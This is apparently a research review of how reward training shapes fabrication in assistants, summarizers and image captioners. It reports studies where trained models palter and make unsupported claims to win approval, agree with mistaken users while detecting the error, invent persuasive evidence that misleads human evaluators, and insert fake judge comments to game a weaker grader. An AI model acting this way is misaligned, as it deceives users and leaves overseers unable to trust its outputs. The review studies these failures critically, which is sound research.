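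The index can't be calculated for an assistant that claims every feature, because there are no denials to compare. It can also be high simply because the model's beliefs hardly vary. For example, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 in a separate test, but every scenario in that test had bad news to disclose, so the model probably held much the same belief in all of them.

Some evidence also suggests that the training affected more than reporting. In the earlier paper, Liang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to spot hallucinated answers to general questions. Its accuracy was 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback in the shop, and 58% after training on hindsight feedback. The model trained on immediate feedback may have become worse at telling true answers from false ones, or just more likely to approve any answer.

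Other researchers have looked for the same gap in models that agree with mistaken users. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a behavioural test. The researchers ask a model a science or mathematics question with no extra context, then ask it again on behalf of a user who claims expertise and states a different answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, it probably hasn't learned anything new about the question.

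*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examined attention heads, the components that move information between words, in twelve open models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, many of the heads that responded most strongly to false statements also responded most strongly when a user stated a mistaken opinion. Switching off these shared heads in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model raised its rate of agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging facts barely changed. The model therefore seems to detect many of the errors it agrees with.

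This evidence concerns facts that the models have learned. A model that never learned when a bridge opened has no belief about the year to suppress. At most, it represents that it lacks the answer, and training could teach it to stop reporting that. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) points out that even a model with accurate internal probabilities can state every answer without qualification.

### Misleading language outside the shop

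Liang and colleagues also had a language model label four kinds of misleading language. Empty rhetoric sounds persuasive but has no substance, and weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement. Paltering means misleading someone with true statements. An unverified claim is a confident assertion without evidence, which makes it the closest of the four to fabrication. They tested the trained assistant in the shop, in 2,400 scenarios covering 100 other assistant roles, and on political questions:

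| Label | Increase in the shop | Increase in other assistant roles | Increase on political questions | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% | 0.18 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% | 0.03 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% | 0.11 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 0.18 |

The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Ten people judged each of 30 scenarios for each label, and they agreed very little on any label. The label for unverified claims is more trustworthy than the low agreement suggests, since the language model matched the majority in 90% of scenarios, compared with 70% for empty rhetoric and paltering.

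The effects were much smaller outside the shop, which isn't surprising because the models had trained only on shopping. These results show how far the habit spread to other settings. Training directly on approval in those settings might have had a larger effect.

Training for approval made the assistant vaguer as well as more prone to unsupported claims. One customer wanted a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, but the list didn't include the filter type for the cheapest one. The trained assistant recommended that vacuum cleaner, saying it "may meet your requirement". This wording gives the customer hope without inventing anything, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that reward models often favour vague answers.

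### Do trained models mislead human evaluators?

The shopping experiment used simulated customers for training and real people only for a final test with prepared answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) relied more on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They paid evaluators to judge whether models' answers were right, with a bonus for correct judgments.

In the reading task, a version of Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Wen and colleagues trained the model with two different reward models, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on users' votes between chatbots. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs, and the reward depended on passing two easy tests.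 Evaluators had ten minutes and could run the programs. The results before and after training were:

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, votes between chatbots | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

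Training raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved the models' accuracy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate, and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, was the cause.

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. Before training, the supposed evidence was sometimes irrelevant or supported the other answer. In one case after training, the model argued that open-access publishing would bring publishers more money and presented a quotation with figures, attributed to a 2006 study by John Houghton and Peter Sheehan. An evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence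 as fabricated, but Houghton and Sheehan did publish a study of open access that year, so the model may have recalled some of the text from its training data. The trained model also picked out genuine fragments of passages that seemed to support wrong answers.

In these examples, invented evidence persuaded people, but Wen and colleagues don't report how often each model invented evidence. The training may have made the inventions more persuasive without making them more frequent.

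### Problems with the reading experiment

Another group of researchers later reran the reading experiment from the published code and found that the model usually hadn't seen enough of the passage to determine the answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them to 482 during training. In the rerun, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

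The reward models had even less information. The appendix by Wen and colleagues lists the inputs of the reward model trained on judgements of arguments as the question, the two options, the chosen answer and the argument, but not the passage. This reward model could score an argument on whether it sounded right but couldn't check it against the passage, so it couldn't reliably reward correct answers. The other reward model didn't receive the passage either while the language model was being trained.

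When the critics gave a newer model and its reward model the full passage, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Among other changes, they made the model give its reasoning before its answer, told the reward model which quotations didn't match the passage, and warned it not to trust them. Accuracy was considerably lower when they again removed most of the passage, but reward and accuracy still didn't move in opposite directions. The original failure must therefore have depended partly on the older model or other details of the set-up. The critics tested only one of the two reward models and didn't repeat the human evaluations. They also found that the code cut off about 30% of the programming problems, but didn't rerun that experiment.

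The original team replied that many training systems shorten long inputs. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to represent people who don't have time to check a long text. They maintained that the experiment showed unintended deception. Their reply describes a real problem, but the original paper presented the setup as a standard training pipeline and didn't explain these restrictions.

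The finding that people accepted more wrong answers still holds for the models that Wen and colleagues tested, but we can't use the reading experiment to estimate how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when the model can't find the answer and the grader can't check it, because training can then improve little besides how convincing the argument is. The rerun suggests that when both have the passage, learning to answer correctly can be the easier way to earn reward. The shopping assistant, by contrast, made false claims even when the correct information was in its list.

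### Larger models and stronger judges

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a much more capable model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, to solve mathematics problems. They rewarded it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions correct. Accuracy on new problems rose to about 73% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The model learned to write in an authoritative tone and to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

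Using several evaluators doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined judgments of several evaluators also improved at first. With further training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell, because it had learned misleading forms of reasoning that most evaluators accepted.

Neither experiment used human raters, and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem isn't the same as an invented fact. Kenton and colleagues did see more direct fabrication when they added a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. They also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then routinely made up quotations instead of finding errors in the mathematics, and it easily swayed the judge.

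## Do summarizers invent details when they are trained to be informative?

The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues was hard to interpret because the model usually saw only about a tenth of the passage. Summarization mostly avoids this problem because the model is given the document, and a checker can compare each detail in the summary with the same text. For example, if a summary of an article about a bridge gives the year it opened, the checker can see whether the article supports that year.

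### Unsupported details can be true

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides unsupported content into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. One source article reports that Zac Goldsmith will be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, probably against Labour's Sadiq Khan. One model's summary called Khan a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic hallucination because it combines names and roles from the article into a false claim. Another summary called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith". The model added the name Nigel from outside the article, so this is an extrinsic hallucination.

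An extrinsic detail can also be true. A third summary gave the year of the election as 2016, which was correct but not in the article. A true statement can even contradict its source. *FaithBench* (2024) gives the example of a passage claiming that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odorless is true but unfaithful to that passage.

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 summaries of BBC articles. The articles supported 67.7% of them. Another 15.5% were absent from the article but true, as when "Mr Juncker" became "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". A further 14.8% were absent and either false or impossible to verify, and 1.9% misused information from the article. Counting the true additions as fabrications would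 therefore roughly double the apparent fabrication rate.

Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were false. Cao and colleagues got a different result, partly because Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so one false word made a summary count as false. Cao and colleagues also tested a stronger model.

### Learning from summaries with unsupported details

Researchers traditionally trained summarizers to imitate human-written reference summaries and scored them with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference. Both practices can reward unsupported details if the references contain them. The problem is severe in XSum, a popular collection of BBC articles that uses each article's opening sentence as the reference and the rest as the source. Journalists often put a name or date in the opening sentence and don't repeat it. Maynez and colleagues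 found unsupported content in 76.9% of 500 XSum references, and in between 73.1% and 79.3% of the summaries from each of four models trained on XSum.

Suppose an article reports that a bridge has closed but doesn't say when it opened, and the reference is "The 1887 bridge has closed". The simplest ROUGE score is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in the two texts:

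| Summary | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge has closed | 4 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| The 1887 bridge has closed | 5 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| The 1883 bridge has closed | 4 | 8/10 = 0.80 |

A correct guess raises the score by 0.11 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.09, so guessing raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above 44%. In general, adding a word raises the expected score if its chance of matching an unmatched word in the reference is more than half the current score. Good summarizers of this period scored about 0.45 on XSum, so even a detail with a 25% chance of matching was worth adding. A wrong year is penalized only because it isn't in the reference, so a correct year that the reference left out would lower the score just as much.

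ROUGE scores correlated only weakly with human judgements of faithfulness, at between 0.16 and 0.20. A classifier that estimated whether the article entailed the summary correlated more strongly, at 0.43.

Most of these models learned by imitation, so their errors don't show what a ROUGE reward does. *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning* (Chern, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests the choice of reward more directly. The researchers ranked several candidate summaries of each article and trained a model to make the higher-ranked ones more likely. When they ranked by ROUGE, human evaluators found 76% of summaries fully supported on CNN and Daily Mail articles and 38% on XSum. When they ranked with either of two measures that compare the summary with the article, the figures were 99% and 50–51%. Relevance ratings fell slightly on CNN and Daily Mail and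 rose slightly on XSum. They didn't have people judge the models before this training, so the ROUGE reward may have added unsupported details or may just have failed to remove them.

### Rewarding summaries that answer questions

A reward can instead depend on whether a summary contains the right information. Huang, Wu and Wang (2020), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward*, turned reference summaries into multiple-choice questions. For example, they removed the subject and the object from "Federal Reserve increases interest rates". The wrong options swapped the two or replaced one with something else from the article, such as "American economy". A separate model read the generated summary and answered the questions, and the reward rose with the probability it gave to the correct answers.

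Three judges compared summaries of 100 New York Times articles. One model had learned from a ROUGE reward alone. The other had both rewards, and also a component that represented the article as a network of entities and relations:

| | ROUGE reward | ROUGE and question rewards, with network | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 4.12 | 4.47 |
| Facts missing their proper context | 26% | 14% | 10% |
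| Wrongly deleted or substituted content | 22% | 9% | 10% |
| Content absent from the article | 9% | 23% | 21% |

Informativeness improved and two kinds of error became much rarer, but content absent from the article became more than twice as common. The design of the questions could explain both changes. The wrong options mix up who did what, so a summary has to get this right to earn the reward. But the questions come from human summaries, about a fifth of which contained content that wasn't in the article. A model can therefore earn reward by adding the same kind of content, and the question reward doesn't penalize other additions.

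The judges didn't check whether the content that was absent from the articles was true, so this isn't clear evidence of fabrication. Huang and colleagues found that human writers often drew on general knowledge, for example by placing events in Massachusetts when the article mentioned only Boston. The network component may also have caused some of the changes.

### Rewarding what a summary helps predict

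Some newer systems reward a summary for helping a reader predict something it will need later. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, use this idea to train a model that keeps running notes for an AI agent. If Y is the answer to a later question and z is the summary, the reward is

log [q(Y | z) / q(Y)],

where q is the probability that another model gives to the right answer, with or without the summary. If the summary raises this probability from 10% to 80%, the reward is 3 bits.

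Jeong and colleagues argue that this reward alone could produce severe hallucination, because the summarizer can write plausible text that points to the right answer even if nothing it has read supports it. The reward penalizes some bad guesses, since a summary that lowers the probability of the right answer from 10% to 1% scores about −3.3 bits. The risk is therefore greatest when the summarizer can guess the answer from general knowledge, or when it invents details that the later question doesn't test. Jeong and colleagues add a second reward for how much the summary reveals about its source text, which invented details are unlikely to increase.

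*SUMONE* (2026) includes a check against the source in its main reward. A model tries to reconstruct hidden parts of the original text from the summary, and a judge scores how much of the original it recovered and how much of the reconstruction is correct. The first score rewards informativeness, while the second can lower the reward if a false detail in the summary leads to a false reconstruction. A length penalty discourages copying the whole text.

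### Adding detail without inventing it

A summary can become much more specific without any obvious loss of accuracy. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to rewrite summaries of 100 news articles four times, adding one to three entities each time without increasing the length. The average number of entities per summary rose from 6.4 to 12.1, while the length stayed at about 70 words. GPT-4 rated how well the article supported each summary, and the average rating stayed between 4.96 and 5.00 out of 5.

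These ratings are weak evidence because GPT-4 was grading its own summaries and nearly every score was close to the maximum. There was also less reason to expect invented details here. The prompt required every added entity to appear in the article, and a news article usually has plenty of unused names and numbers. GPT-4 also wasn't trained during the experiment, so it couldn't learn that inventing entities was easier than finding them.

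### Headlines written to attract readers

Headline writers have a stronger incentive to exaggerate. Song, Shuai and colleagues (2020), in *Attractive or Faithful?*, trained a model to pick a sentence from an article and rewrite it as a headline. The reward combined overlap with the real headline and a prediction of whether the new one would attract many comments. People preferred to click on this model's headlines over those of a similar model without the popularity reward 63% of the time. They judged the two models' headlines relevant about equally often, and overlap with the real headlines fell slightly, from 34.8 to 34.2 on a 100-point scale.

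Song and colleagues conclude that the headlines remained faithful, but neither measure would reliably detect an invented number, because a headline can be relevant to a story and share most of its words with the original while getting one fact wrong. The model took about 95% of its words from the article, so it had little room to add new names, but it could still combine copied words into a false claim.

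Training a model too hard to attract readers can also make its language unnatural before it produces convincing falsehoods. In *Clickbait?* (2019), Xu, Wu and colleagues found that maximizing a sensationalism score produced unnatural phrases, so they balanced it with training to imitate existing headlines. In *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026), Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues instead steer the model away from clickbait while it writes. Their clickbait score targets exaggerated style, so it might not catch a false claim in a sober headline.

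### Rewarding support from the article

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, directly rewarded summaries for being supported by the article. They started with an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained to imitate XSum reference summaries. For each summary the model wrote, a classifier estimated the probability that the article entailed it. The reward was the logarithm of this probability, combined with a penalty for departing from the starting model. The reward didn't use the reference summary.

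With a weak penalty, the results were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that people judged fully supported | 27.3% | 56.6% |
| Summaries that people judged to cover the important points | 61.6% | 78.0% |
| Summaries that the classifier accepted | 63.9% | 94.7% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 |

Shorter summaries have fewer places for errors, but this explains only part of the gain. If errors were spread evenly over the words, cutting the length by this much would raise the share of fully supported summaries to only about 35%. The model also seems to have removed details that were more likely to be wrong.

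In a version trained with a stronger penalty, Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's result changed during training. In 27 cases the model had dropped a detail, such as the suspicion of manslaughter behind an arrest. In 13 it had used a broader description, for example by replacing "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth". The summaries contained less information, but people still judged them better at covering the important points.

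Under the same settings, a smaller T5 model with 220 million parameters learned to satisfy the classifier more easily, by writing summaries about half as long as the references.

The classifier also accepted far more summaries than people did. Of 39 summaries from the trained summarizer that people rejected, 28 had small additions such as names, numbers or job titles, and the classifier accepted most of these. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article. Roit and colleagues suggest that the classifier sometimes relied on information from its own training instead of the text.

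Removing true details that the source doesn't state may not improve a summary for readers who care more about truth than strict faithfulness. Cao and colleagues designed a reward meant to keep such details. They compare how probable a name or number is before and after a model reads the article. Reading about Mr Juncker's speech to the European Parliament should make "Jean-Claude" much more probable, even if the first name never appears. If the article barely changes the probability, the detail is more likely to be false. Their classifier told true entities from false ones with 91% accuracy, and penalizing the entities it marked as false made summaries more factual without making them copy more from the source.

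Roit and colleagues also compared their imitation-trained model with an earlier RLHF model, which was trained on human preferences. On Reddit posts, the RLHF model's summaries were about a third longer (37.1 tokens against 27.7), but the classifier accepted about the same share of them (94.6% against 94.1%). Preference training therefore doesn't seem to have made these longer summaries less faithful, although the two models had different starting points and the classifier misses many small additions.

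### Is faithfulness just copying?

The easiest way to write a faithful summary is to copy sentences from the article. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, measured how much of the improvement from earlier methods came from copying. They divided training examples into four groups by how many of the reference's words appeared in the article, then trained a separate model on each group. On Gigaword, a collection of news headlines, the results were:

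| Model | Words taken from the article | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second group | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third group | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| Trained on all examples | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| Ignoring examples that were hard to predict | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| Ignoring words that a checker found unsupported | 78.2% | 86.3% |
| Choosing the least copied summary that seems faithful | 64.6% | 84.2% |

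The two methods that ignore some of the training data were more faithful than the model trained on all examples, but they also copied more. Interpolating between the third and fourth groups suggests that this much copying alone would give a score of about 88%, so their gains were no better than copying would provide.

Ladhak and colleagues did better with the last method, a selector trained to choose among summaries from the first four models. Its choices were slightly more faithful than summaries from the model trained on all examples, and they copied much less. When the researchers used human judgements to choose instead, faithfulness reached 98%, with only 63.6% of words taken from the article. The models often produced a faithful rewording, so the harder problem was recognizing it.

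The entailment reward also increased the share of summary words that came from the article, from 68.9% to 75.0%. Some of this increase would happen without more copying, because removing an invented name removes a word that isn't in the article. The copied stretches stayed very short, so the model wasn't reproducing whole sentences. Without a curve like Ladhak and colleagues' for XSum, it's hard to say exactly how much of the gain came from using the article's wording.

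Encouraging summarizers to copy doesn't always give an extra gain in faithfulness. *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (2023) describes training on pairs in which the better summary copied much more than the worse one. Faithfulness scores improved by 0.131, compared with an average of 0.133 across all the ways of choosing pairs. Copying may also make answers less appealing. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) discusses an earlier audit of answers with citations, in which closer copying was associated with more accurate citations, which were in turn associated with lower perceived usefulness.

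### Unsupported details in newer summaries

Most of the summarizers above are small by current standards and learned from reference summaries. People now often just ask a general-purpose language model for a summary. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o mark unsupported passages in such summaries. The shares with at least one unsupported passage were:

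| Source | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 64% | 17% |
| BBC articles (XSum) | 70% | 25% |
| Chat conversations | 83% | 30% |

The larger model's 25% on XSum is far below the over 70% that Maynez and colleagues found in 2020. The checking methods differ, but much of the improvement is probably real, since the newer models are stronger and weren't imitating XSum's references for this task. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025), the same 8-billion-parameter model's long summaries of Wikipedia text scored between 79% and 87% for faithfulness, and the scores didn't decline steadily as the source grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

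Both Llama models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may make far fewer errors. These rates also don't show how much reward training contributed, because neither study compared the models before and after it.

Training on the same marked passages can correct a model more precisely than training on a single score for the whole summary. Huang, Yan and their co-authors trained models to make the unsupported words less likely while still learning from fully supported summaries. This worked better than the two other methods they tried for using the marked errors.

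## Do captions rewarded for being distinctive describe things that are not there?

Image captioning allows a more direct test than summarization because researchers have trained captioners directly to be distinctive. Their aim was to make captions less generic. In *Show, Tell and Discriminate*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) describe a captioner that gave two different pictures the same caption, "A vase with flowers sitting on a table". About half the captions from conventional captioners were exact copies of captions in the training data. Liu and colleagues therefore rewarded captions that let a second model find the right picture, a method called self-retrieval.

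### How the self-retrieval reward works

Liu and colleagues first train a retrieval model on photographs with human captions, so that it gives a high similarity score to a caption and a picture that match. They then freeze this model. The captioner, which has already learned to imitate human captions, writes a caption for a target picture. The retrieval model scores the caption against the target and against the other pictures in the batch, which serve as distractors. The reward is

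−max(0, m − s_target + s_rival),

where s_target is the target's score, s_rival is the highest score of any distractor, and m is a margin. The reward reaches its maximum of zero when the target beats every distractor by at least m. Policy-gradient training then makes high-reward captions more likely.

Suppose the target shows a woman in a white dress on a beach, next to a red umbrella. Two other beach photographs show women in blue and green dresses, with nothing red in either. With m = 0.2, the rewards might be:

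| Caption | Distractors and retrieval model | Target's score | Best distractor's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman on a beach | Nothing red in the distractors | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| A woman in a red dress on a beach | Nothing red in the distractors | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A woman in a red dress on a beach | One distractor shows a red dress | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| A woman in a red dress on a beach | Nothing red in the distractors, and the model connects colours to objects | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

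The red dress is false, but the caption still gets the full reward if the umbrella is the only red thing in the three photographs and the retrieval model matches "red" to it. If another woman really is wearing red, the caption does worse than the plain one. If the retrieval model connects colours to objects, the false caption fits both the target and the distractors less well than the plain caption does. The reward stays the same because it depends only on the difference between the scores, so a falsehood that fits none of the pictures may go unpenalised.

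A true caption that mentioned the umbrella could also earn the full reward. The incentive to write "red dress" therefore matters most when the captioner can't reliably see which object is red.

Liu and colleagues combined this reward with CIDEr, a measure of how closely a caption's wording matches human captions. The share of captions that retrieved their own picture as the top result rose from 27.5% to 33.0%, and CIDEr rose from 112.7 to 117.1. When they weighted the retrieval reward four times as heavily, CIDEr was only 113.7. They didn't measure whether the added details were true.

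### Fewer invented objects, then more

In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) trained a captioner on the retrieval reward alone. Their retrieval model was CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, and each target image had 99 randomly chosen distractors. On COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, retrieval accuracy rose from 74.2% to 84.8%, while CIDEr fell only from 108.6 to 105.4.

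On Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images, CIDEr fell much further, from 87.2 to 55.3. Yet the new captions helped people pick out the right image better than the original web text did. The web text is a low standard; for example, one caption reads "digital art selected for the #". A caption can also be useful for this task without being accurate.

Gaur, Singh and Tapaswi (2024), in *No Detail Left Behind*, repeated this kind of training and counted the objects in the captions that weren't in the human annotations of 10,000 images:

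| Captioner | Hallucinated objects | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Before retrieval training | 1,255 | 107.8 |
| After 20 passes through the training images | 1,033 | 108.2 |
| After 100 passes | 1,102 | 92.4 |

The retrieval reward for distinctiveness at first reduced hallucinated objects by about 18%. Gaur and colleagues explain that imitation teaches a captioner to use common phrases even when they don't fit the picture, and the reward discourages this. With longer training, retrieval accuracy kept improving, but about a third of the reduction in hallucinated objects disappeared. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated also rose, so the increase in errors wasn't only because the captions named more objects.

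These counts cover only objects. Gaur and colleagues also noticed invented attributes, such as colours, and attribute part of the fall in CIDEr to them, but didn't count them. A lower CIDEr score doesn't show that a caption contains invented details because CIDEr, like ROUGE, also penalises true details that the references leave out. For example, "A woman serving a hot dog to a man" scored lower than a vaguer caption about people in front of a food truck.

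Attribute errors became more noticeable when Gaur and colleagues also trained the part of the captioner that processes the image. One caption described a train as red when the forklift was the red object, the same kind of error as the red dress on the beach. They suggest that the retrieval reward treats a caption largely as an unordered collection of words, and that CLIP is poor at connecting attributes to objects.

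Distractors that look more like the target image increase the incentive to include fine detail, but they may also encourage errors. Gaur and colleagues trained the image-processing part of a captioning model against groups of similar pictures. Its captions then identified the right picture among three similar ones 63.1% of the time, compared with 53.3% after ordinary retrieval training. However, CIDEr fell from 108.2 to 85.8, and the researchers saw more hallucinations and misplaced attributes.

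Liu and colleagues had already found that distractors ranked between 100th and 1,000th in similarity worked better for training than the most similar ones. One human caption, about a long restaurant table with rattan chairs, also fitted some of the other pictures retrieved with it. If no true detail that the captioner can detect separates the target from a distractor, it can increase its reward only by adding something else.

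### Captions that exploit CLIP

A simpler reward is CLIP's similarity score between the caption and the target image, without distractors. In principle, this should discourage falsehood more reliably, because a detail that lowers the target's score always lowers the reward. But it also rewards any text that CLIP happens to score highly.

Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) trained a captioner this way in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*. Its captions retrieved the right picture first 42.5% of the time, compared with 29.5% for human captions, but its CIDEr score fell from 110.3 to 11.2. One caption about planes at an airport ended with "motion position area motionn", which looks more like noise that CLIP scored highly than an invented fact.

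Cho and colleagues then trained CLIP to recognise ungrammatical captions and added a grammar score to the reward. The CIDEr score recovered to 71.0, but retrieval accuracy fell to 35.8%. When people compared these captions with those of a captioner trained on CIDEr, they preferred the new captions 51% of the time and the CIDEr captions 31% of the time. Neither the automatic measures nor the preference test counted false details.

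*Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) uses the faulty captions to improve the reward. Its method, Self-Cap, starts with captioners trained on two CLIP-based scores. These captioners soon learn to produce repetitive text, some of which appears to be unsupported by the image. One caption for a picture of people at a restaurant table mentions a "boat setting of wine". Moratelli and colleagues add such captions to CLIP's training data as examples that match no image, alongside human captions paired with their images. They then use the retrained CLIP to reward a new captioner.

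In one version of the experiment, the average number of repeated words per caption fell from 11.2 with the ordinary CLIP reward to 2.6 with Self-Cap, and CIDEr rose from 1.1 to 81.4. The new captions were still distinctive, retrieving the right picture first 47.1% of the time, compared with 25.7% for a captioner trained on CIDEr. Using faulty captions from the trained captioners also worked much better than using human captions with artificial errors, such as repeated or swapped words, which gave a CIDEr of 41.2.

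This is good evidence that a reward model can learn from the ways captioners exploit it. It is weaker evidence about fabrication, because Moratelli and colleagues measured repetition but not hallucination. The faulty captions are easy to recognise by their style, so the retrained CLIP may have learned to reject clumsy writing without getting better at rejecting a fluent but false caption about a red dress.

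### Editing true captions

The strongest evidence that a distinctiveness reward discourages fabrication comes from Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*. To measure how specific a caption was, they used CLIP to rank 5,000 images by how well they matched it. If the target, the image the caption was written for, ranks 1, the caption fits it better than any other image. They then had GPT-4o-mini make one detail false in each of 37 detailed captions they had checked for errors, repeating this three times per caption. The target's mean rank worsened from 17.05 to 30.91 (p = 0.017).

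A false detail can lower the target picture's rank because CLIP compares the caption with the actual picture. If a caption mentions a black dog and the picture has no dog, the caption usually matches the target less well, while some other pictures do contain black dogs. CLIP differs from a listener that must reconstruct the target from the text alone, as in some methods for training a model to describe a model's activations.

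But each edit replaced a true detail with a false one, so some of the worsening could come from losing the true detail. The experiment doesn't show whether adding a false detail is worse than leaving it out. That comparison matters because a captioner that can't see what colour the dress is has to either guess the colour or leave it out.

The average effect of false details is also a poor guide to what training would find. If nine false details in ten worsen the target's rank by 20 places and one improves it by 20, the average false detail worsens the rank by 16 places. Reinforcement learning would still make the helpful one more common, provided the captioner can learn when to use it. GPT-4o-mini wasn't searching for such details, whereas training a captioner for many passes effectively is a search for them. Kapur and colleagues acknowledge that hallucinations that happen to distinguish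 the target are the most likely to go undetected.

They also point out that the measure depends on which other images are in the collection. If green walls are rarer there than bathrooms with two toilets, mentioning a green wall will seem more specific than mentioning two toilets, even if two toilets are rarer in the real world. A captioner trained on that collection would learn to mention green walls, and might sometimes do so when the wall is another colour.

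Captions can be distinctive and short. When Kapur and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible, its descriptions became much shorter and slightly more specific. A captioner can therefore earn a distinctiveness reward by choosing better details, without making more claims.

### Training for detail and accuracy together

Gaur and colleagues tried to keep captions accurate by starting from a captioner trained on more detailed captions. To make these, they combined several human captions of each picture, then added details from a vision-language model that didn't conflict with the human captions. They also introduced similar distractors gradually. Compared with ordinary retrieval training from the same starting point, accuracy at picking the captioned picture from three similar ones rose from 59.1% to 65.2%, and CIDEr rose slightly instead of falling. Adding CIDEr to the reward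 improved both measures again. They didn't report hallucination counts for this final captioner, and 7 of the 60 detailed training captions they checked contained hallucinations.

Training on more detailed captions can also reduce accuracy. *ReflectCAP* (2026) fine-tuned two vision-language models on 9,647 detailed human captions, and both became substantially less factual. When trained instead on captions that the paper's own method generated for the same images, the models stayed as factual as before and covered more of each picture. The likely reason is that people describe details the models can't see, which are similar to the unfamiliar facts in the experiments by Kang and colleagues.

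*Re3Cap* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead helps the model correct its captions during training. The method uses the picture to find similar pictures and their descriptions, and uses the model's caption to find similar descriptions. If a detail recurs only in the descriptions found with the caption, the model may have hallucinated it. If it recurs only in those found with the picture, the model may have left it out. The model rewrites its caption using these hints and receives a reward for the new version. It also learns to produce the improved caption from the picture alone, so it doesn't need the hints after training.

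For the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the scores out of 100 on one test set were:

| Training | Objects | Attributes | Relations between objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 46.3 | 23.8 |
| Imitating detailed captions | 75.7 | 57.1 | 39.6 |
| CLIP reward | 68.3 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| CLIP reward with Re3Cap | 70.5 | 53.8 | 30.3 |
| Similar-picture reward | 77.6 | 58.5 | 44.2 |
| Similar-picture reward with Re3Cap | 77.8 | 59.3 | 46.0 |

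The similar-picture reward is high when the caption retrieves pictures that resemble the original. The caption doesn't have to distinguish the original from near-duplicates, so the model may have less incentive to invent a distinguishing detail. For this model, changing the reward made a much larger difference than adding Re3Cap. The gains from Re3Cap were larger for a weaker model, LLaVA-1.5-7B.

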